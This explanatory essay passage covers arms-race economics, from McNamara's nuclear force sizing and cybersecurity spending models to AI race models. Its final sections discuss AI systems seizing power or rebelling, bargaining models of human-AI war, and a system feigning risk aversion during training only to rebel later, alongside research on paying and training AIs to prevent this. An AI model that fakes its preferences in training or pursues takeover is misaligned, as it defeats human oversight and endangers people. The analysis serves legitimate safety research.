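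The ceiling applied to delivered warheads, so the size of the arsenal still depended on what the Soviet Union built. In the 1965 programme, the estimated cost of being able to deliver 400 warheads against the expected Soviet forces was $16.8 billion over ten years. If the Soviet Union had twice as many long-range missiles as expected and defences around 25 cities, the estimate rose to $28.5 billion.

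But a country can also protect a force by making each weapon harder to destroy. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compares Minuteman with Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The figures below are the ten-year cost per thousand pounds of payload that would survive and work.

| Missile | Small Soviet attack | Large Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | $6.9 million | $62.0 million |
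| Polaris A-3 | $31.8 million | $31.8 million |

Buying more Minuteman missiles was the cheapest way to add payload that would survive a small attack. Submarine-launched Polaris missiles could add payload that would survive a large attack for about half the price of Minuteman, and this cost did not rise when the Soviet Union added missiles. A government that relied on submarines could therefore stop adding weapons sooner.

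The United States also built more than it needed because it planned for the worst case. McNamara later wrote that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union had stronger reasons to build. Henry Kissinger, a former Secretary of State, said in 1979 that it had only 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, compared with about 2,000 for the United States. Because the Soviet Union had so few, each additional weapon that could survive an American attack still added a great deal to its ability to retaliate. By the 1964 estimates, 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 42 percent of Americans.

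### Weapons aimed at weapons

Once a country can destroy enough cities, it may want more warheads to destroy the other side's weapons before they are used, a strategy called counterforce. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out that the set of cities to target is nearly constant, while the number of weapons to destroy depends on what the other side builds and how well it protects them. A missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch would probably fail against one built to withstand 2,000.

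Counterforce also has diminishing returns. Suppose the rival has 1,000 silos and each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. One warhead for each silo destroys 700, a second adds 210, and a third adds only 63. But if the rival builds another 1,000 silos, the attacker has 1,000 new targets, and the return on extra warheads rises again.

If each missile carries one warhead and each side wants two warheads for every enemy silo, each side needs twice as many missiles as the other. They cannot both have that, so the arms race has no natural end. If each missile carries three warheads, two equal forces of 1,000 missiles can both meet the requirement. Either side could fire 667 missiles, aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 enemy silos and keep 333 missiles in reserve. Neither side needs more missiles for this purpose, but each has a strong reason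 to fire first.

By the early 1980s, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American missile silo. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. The United States would then hold back its remaining weapons, because the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities in response. Soviet leaders could exploit that expectation in a crisis without firing a missile.

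Bundy, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that such an attack would not succeed, and that no Soviet leader could count on the United States not to retaliate. They argued that the ability to retaliate against cities was therefore enough, provided that warning and command systems worked. Leitenberg judges that most published estimates greatly exaggerated American losses from such an attack, because they ignored uncertainty about how missiles would perform in a massive simultaneous launch. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that the vulnerability of one part of the force did not really matter while other parts remained safe. Nobody could test the claim about retaliation, because it depends on what leaders would do after an attack.

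McNamara used assured destruction, a calculation based on destroying cities, to limit how many nuclear weapons the United States bought. It never described how the country planned to use them. Leitenberg finds that American war plans had been aimed mainly at military targets since the early 1950s. Under McNamara, the military continued to assign many of its weapons to targets other than cities.

### Limiting the damage

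McNamara accepted that extra weapons might also save American lives by destroying Soviet weapons before they were launched. In the 1964 memorandum he compared the extra weapons with fallout shelters and missile defences, assuming that the Soviet Union would not attack cities until the United States had struck back at military targets.

| Spending on limiting damage | Americans killed |
|---|---|
| None | 163 million |
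| $5 billion | 120 million |
| $10 billion | 82 million |
| $20 billion | 59 million |
| $30 billion | 41 million |

The first $10 billion saves 81 million lives and the last $10 billion saves 18 million. Saving 18 million lives would still seem well worth the money, so diminishing returns alone don't explain why McNamara rejected the larger programmes. His stronger argument was that the Soviet Union could cancel the gain at lower cost by adding missiles. In the 1965 estimates, the United States with the heaviest defences would lose 50 to 80 million people in a Soviet first strike. If the Soviet Union responded to those defences by building a much larger force, the United States would spend about $8 billion more in total and lose 75 to 100 million.

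Boylan and colleagues doubted that the Soviet Union would respond so readily. They noted that it did not significantly improve its bomber force when the United States greatly expanded its air defences in the 1950s. McNamara's conclusion therefore depended on a prediction about Soviet behaviour as well as on the damage curve.

### Budgets and domestic politics

The number of American missiles also reflected a political compromise. Bundy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2011), said McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number large enough, not because he could show the country needed them. The Air Force wanted from 2,400 to 10,000.

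The services wanted to protect their budgets, but they also had military arguments. Supporters of a large bomber force pointed out that the Soviet Union was spending the equivalent of $6 billion to $8 billion a year, and using 500,000 people, to defend against bombers. They argued that without that threat it could have put the money into missiles. McNamara answered that most of this cost did not depend on how many bombers the United States had. Soviet planners could not know which targets the bombers would attack, so they had to defend every target even against a small force.

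Fear of Soviet intentions added to the pressure in the 1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how an influential group of American experts saw new Soviet missiles as an attempt to gain the ability to win with a first strike. In 1976 an outside panel known as Team B supported this view, and its conclusions influenced American intelligence estimates. The same missiles could have served to protect the Soviet ability to retaliate. In his draft memorandum, McNamara had interpreted an earlier Soviet missile programme in that way, as a response to fear of an American first strike.

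### Two large rivals

The arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but the US military still based its requirements on how many targets it wanted to cover. At hearings on the START II arms treaty in the 1990s, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 3,500 warheads would still threaten a broad enough range of targets. The later New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each under its own counting rules. In early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists estimated total military stockpiles, including warheads in storage, at about 4,300 for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China.

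China's growing force has revived the argument about how large a nuclear arsenal is enough. In 2023 a commission appointed by the US Congress recommended changing American forces, partly because China was adding targets. By then China had built at least 300 new missile silos. Assigning two warheads to each would take at least 600, more than a third of the number New START allowed. If Russia and China might act together, the United States could not count on one set of warheads to cover both.

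If the United States aims only to retaliate against cities, new Chinese silos add no targets. A second rival adds a second set of cities, but the United States planned for this in the 1960s. In his 1965 programme, McNamara concluded that American missiles could meet the assured-destruction standard against the Soviet Union and China at the same time. More Chinese missiles would still matter if they threatened the American weapons meant for retaliation, though they would pose little danger to submarines at sea. The two sides of this dispute can therefore agree on how many warheads each country has and still disagree about how many the United States needs, because they want the weapons to do different things.

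### When a secure system needs no more spending

A company protecting its data can put a price on the damage, so it can calculate a stopping point more directly. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model. Let L be the loss from a breach, v the chance of a breach with existing protection, and S(z, v) the chance that remains after the company spends z more. The net benefit of the new spending is

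[v − S(z, v)]L − z

As with brigades, the company should stop when the next dollar spent would save less than a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains two further assumptions: each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and spending can bring the risk close to zero but cannot eliminate it.

Suppose a breach would cost $1 million, and the chance of one after new spending is

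S = v × 40,000/(40,000 + z)

so that the first $40,000 halves the risk. The best new spending is then √(40,000vL) − 40,000, or nothing if that figure is negative.

| Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Best new spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 4% | $40,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 16% | $160,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
| 36% | $360,000 | $80,000 | 22% |
| 64% | $640,000 | $120,000 | 19% |

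At a 2 percent risk, the first dollar reduces the expected loss by only 50 cents, so the company should leave its system as it is. For the same reason, B sent no brigades against a garrison of more than 100.

A very vulnerable system may also not be worth spending money on. Suppose instead that $200,000 of protection squares the chance of a breach. It would reduce a 40 percent chance to 16 percent, which saves $240,000 on average. But it would reduce a 90 percent chance only to 81 percent, saving $90,000, and a 5 percent chance to 0.25 percent, saving less than $48,000. If the company can also buy smaller or larger amounts at the same rate, it does best to spend nothing when the initial chance is below about 8 percent or above about 77 percent. Gordon and Loeb therefore warn that a company should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable data.

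### The 37 percent limit

The model is best known for the result that a company should generally spend no more than 37 percent of the expected loss on security (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). The exact fraction is 1/e, where e is about 2.718.

The limit holds if no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let u be the expected loss that remains when the company has spent the best amount, z. The last dollar saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/u of the remaining loss, and each earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction. The original expected loss, vL, must therefore have been at least u·e^(z/u), so

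z ≤ u·ln(vL/u)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, vL/e, when u = vL/e. In that extreme case, a company with an expected loss of $100,000 spends about $37,000 and still expects to lose about $37,000.

Without this condition, it can be worth spending more than 37 percent of the expected loss. Suppose a security system costs $90,000, removes almost all of a $100,000 expected loss, and does nothing until it is complete. The company should buy it, although it costs 90 percent of the expected loss. Even when the condition holds, 37 percent is a maximum rather than a recommended budget, and spending in the first example never exceeded 25 percent.

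### When attackers respond

In the model, the threat is fixed, but attackers may give up if a system becomes too hard to break into. Suppose an attacker would gain $500,000 from a breach and must pay $10,000 to attempt one. The attacker will try only if the chance of success is above 2 percent. A breach would still cost the company $1 million, and its first $40,000 of new spending would still halve the risk.

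| Attacker's chance of success before new spending | Best spending if the attack is certain | Best spending if the attacker can give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $0 |
| 3% | $0 | $20,000 |
| 3.9% | $0 | $38,000 |
| 5% | About $5,000 | About $5,000 |

At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30,000. Spending $20,000 lowers the attacker's chance of success to 2 percent, and the attacker gives up, so the company avoids the whole loss. The spending is worthwhile even though it is two thirds of the expected loss, well above the 37 percent limit. The company should spend almost its whole expected loss on deterrence when vulnerability is just below 4 percent, but just above that level deterrence costs too much and the best spending drops to almost nothing. A small error in estimating vulnerability can therefore change the right budget from about $40,000 to almost zero.

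Attackers can also respond by trying harder, as B did when it valued the province much more than A did. If they find new weaknesses, the chance of a breach rises again even if the company's system has not changed. A company that was right to spend nothing this year may then need to spend next year, like a state whose garrison has worn out.

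## Races for AI and conflict between people and AI systems

In the races described so far, a player goes faster by spending more money or effort. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can also go faster by taking fewer precautions, and an accident could harm their rivals and everyone else. Models of AI races therefore cover whether a lead makes a developer more careful, as well as whether it makes the developer slow down.

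### How a lead can pay for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

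Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, A leads B by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, B can win only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which gives it slightly less than a 20 percent chance of success. If B lets A win, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2. B therefore has no reason to undercut A, but it would have one if A chose a higher safety level. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

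So each extra 0.1 of lead raises A's safety level by 0.2, until the lead reaches 0.5. Beyond that, A can take every precaution and still win, so it gains nothing from a larger lead. But the model takes capabilities as given, so it does not show whether A would stop trying to improve them.

Only a large lead makes A safer, and teams that discover they are close take fewer precautions. With two teams and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster.

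| Capabilities drawn from | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The wider range makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking, so teams gain less by cutting corners.

### When the laggard cuts corners

In that model the most capable team always wins, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) a state that is behind can win by deploying a technology before it understands the risks. Two states learn about the technology over time. Each can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster costs both states 1. Since e is below 1, losing is never as bad as a disaster.

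Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, but deploying now would give it a 30 percent chance of victory and a 10 percent chance of disaster. Deploying would then lower its chance of losing by 40 percentage points. If e is 0.8, that reduction is worth 0.32, which is more than the expected loss from disaster, 0.10, so the laggard deploys. If e is 0.2, the reduction is worth only 0.08, and the laggard waits. It also waits if e is 0.8 but its chance of victory is only 2 percent.

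In the full model the laggard may also catch up, which gives it another reason to wait. Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard deploys early only if enmity and the performance of its less advanced technology are both high enough. In that case catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard can then get the same performance at less risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it holds back while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

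If a trailing rival is hostile and capable, the leader may deploy its AI sooner to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. A moderate lead can therefore make the leader take more risks. The race is often safest when the lead is so large that the rival gives up.

Safety research can have a similar double effect. In one example with e = 0.3, the laggard holds back when its most powerful version carries a disaster risk of 17 to 20 percent. If research lowers the risk to just below 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

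A state that is ahead has a better chance of mastering the technology first, after which it can win without risk. But in the model, knowledge grows at a fixed rate and requires no spending, so the model cannot show whether a leader would spend less on research. Stafford and colleagues expect that if laggards could drop out, effort and corner-cutting would peak near the point where laggards do so.

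### When the most reckless rival sets the risk

A cautious leader offers little protection if any developer can cause the disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who each choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a later contest, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so any player with tighter ones could loosen them to that level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk.

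All players choose the same level in any equilibrium where no one randomises, even if they value winning differently. The player who values winning most determines which levels can last.

Suppose each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and each 1 percent by which the loosest player exceeds a safe level of looseness adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Two players in a lottery contest can then stay at the safe level, by Polborn's condition, if neither values winning at more than 0.5. With ten players the limit rises to 1.25, because each gains less by pulling slightly ahead. If the two-player contest has a decisiveness of 4, the limit falls to about 0.11, so even players who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win may take risks. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, since one player's restraint doesn't lower the risk if the others show none.

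In this model, a small lead is worth more when the contest is more decisive, but returns still diminish once a player is well ahead. The players start level and stay level in equilibrium, so the result does not cover a developer with a large head start.

### Whether to race at all

Commentators often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that this is wrong if the danger is great enough. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and losing control of the AI is worth −9 to both sides. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, a side that builds while the other pauses expects

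(1 − q) − 9q

This is negative when q is above 10 percent, so each side would rather pause if it is sure the other will. The game is then a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. If losing control were only as bad as losing the race, q would have to exceed 50 percent for each side to prefer pausing when the other pauses.

The 10 percent limit does not depend on who is ahead, but a lead changes how attractive a race is. By the same arithmetic, a side with an 80 percent chance of winning prefers a race to a mutual pause when q is below about 6 percent, while its rival prefers the pause at any q. In this model, a larger lead gives a side more reason to race because its chance of winning the whole prize is higher and the payoffs include no deduction for racing itself.

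The essay assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team far ahead can be safe and still win. A side would gain by breaking a pause if it could then cut the risk to 3 percent by taking its time, even if an open race carried a risk of 30 percent. In that case, a pause would need enforcement as well as trust.

### Giving an AI system something to lose

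An AI system could itself be a party to a conflict if it pursued goals that its developers did not intend. It would have little reason not to rebel if it expected the developers to modify it or shut it down anyway. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes paying AI systems for their work and training them so that each further unit of resources matters less to them. This diminishing value, called concave utility, can also make a rich state less interested in winning an oilfield.

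Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it will cooperate only if it receives a secure share of at least 20 percent. If its utility is the square root of its share, 4 percent is enough, because √0.04 = 0.2.

Square-root utility helps much less when a takeover is likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function with an upper limit:

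u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here e is the mathematical constant, w is the system's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra dollars lose value. In the main example α is 0.01, so the system values controlling the universe barely more than having $1,000. The table shows the smallest offer that would secure cooperation under each kind of utility.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay as promised | Proportional utility | Square-root utility | Limited utility, α = 0.01 |
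|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% of everything | 4% of everything | $23 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 31% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | 96% | $394 |
| 50% | 40% | No offer works | No offer works | No offer works |

Both chances are the AI system's own estimates. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a payment worth $394 today equals about 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the system would need about $1,000 a day, which could still be much less than its work was worth. If α were too large, the system might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

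With this utility function, a system's existing wealth does not affect its choices between gambles, whereas a system with square-root utility would accept larger gambles as it grew richer.

### Whether such preferences can be trained and last

Thornley and MacAskill's main doubt is whether training on small gambles would affect an AI system's choice about taking over the world. Developers cannot safely train a system by giving it real chances to take over. A system that already wanted vast resources might also pretend to be risk-averse during training and rebel later.

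They also consider whether an intelligent system would reason its way out of preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. They find the preference unwise but see no clear reason for the system to abandon it. Because the preference is consistent, nobody could exploit the system through a series of trades that left it worse off. Offering the gamble repeatedly would not change this, because a system that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set. But real systems could only approximate such preferences.

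Early experiments in training models to be risk-averse have partly succeeded. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on hypothetical gambles with astronomical prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 percent of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70 percent, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 percent. A system that chose to rebel in three cases out of ten would offer little security, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet reliable enough for a failsafe.

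Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, took a broader approach. They described a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. They then changed the test's format, for example by having the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the target option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained on the original format.

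For two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. The larger character-trained Gemma model was also too cautious on every question whose options were nearly equal in value. All four models came to prefer more immediate rewards, which could make promises of later payment less effective. Both experiments measured answers to test questions, so neither shows how a model would behave if it could really seize power.

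### Bargaining with AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and the AI side would win half the time. The AI side would then expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the resources by fighting, so it would prefer peace if it held more than that. If its utility were the square root of its resources, holding more than 20 percent would be enough. Goldstein excludes AI systems that are vastly stronger than people, because they could fight and lose almost nothing.

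War between people and AI systems, like war between states, is more likely if the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores are weak evidence of military strength, there has been no earlier war between them to learn from, and people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient.

Rapid progress could also give people the same reason to attack early that a declining state has. Suppose the AI side would win a war 10 percent of the time today but 60 percent of the time next year. People would expect to get 72 percent of the resources from a war today. If they waited, the AI side would expect to get 48 percent from a war next year, so people could keep at most 52 percent. An agreement to let people switch AI systems off, or to let the systems improve themselves, would also shift power between the two sides.

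Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also warns that a war between people and AI systems might be hard to limit. Human enemies can spare each other's civilians and cities, but AI systems may have neither, so people could not offer equivalent restraint in return. Giving AI systems their own territory might create a recognisable boundary.

### Whether an AI system would believe the promise

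Payments cannot prevent a rebellion if the AI system does not expect to receive them. With the utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, no sum is large enough unless the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Payments would therefore deter a system confident of victory only if it trusted people almost completely to pay.

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge several reasons an AI system might distrust an offer of payment. People control nearly all the information it receives, and developers and users are likely to make fake offers. Payment may also have to wait until people can judge the work, and society may have changed by then. A system paid to help make its successors safe might expect people to break the deal once they no longer needed its help.

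They propose making real payments from the start, publishing the commitments, and setting up a charitable trust legally required to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Stronger measures would let AI systems own property and enter into contracts. Small payments make it easier to build a record of kept promises, which nobody could do with offers of half the universe.
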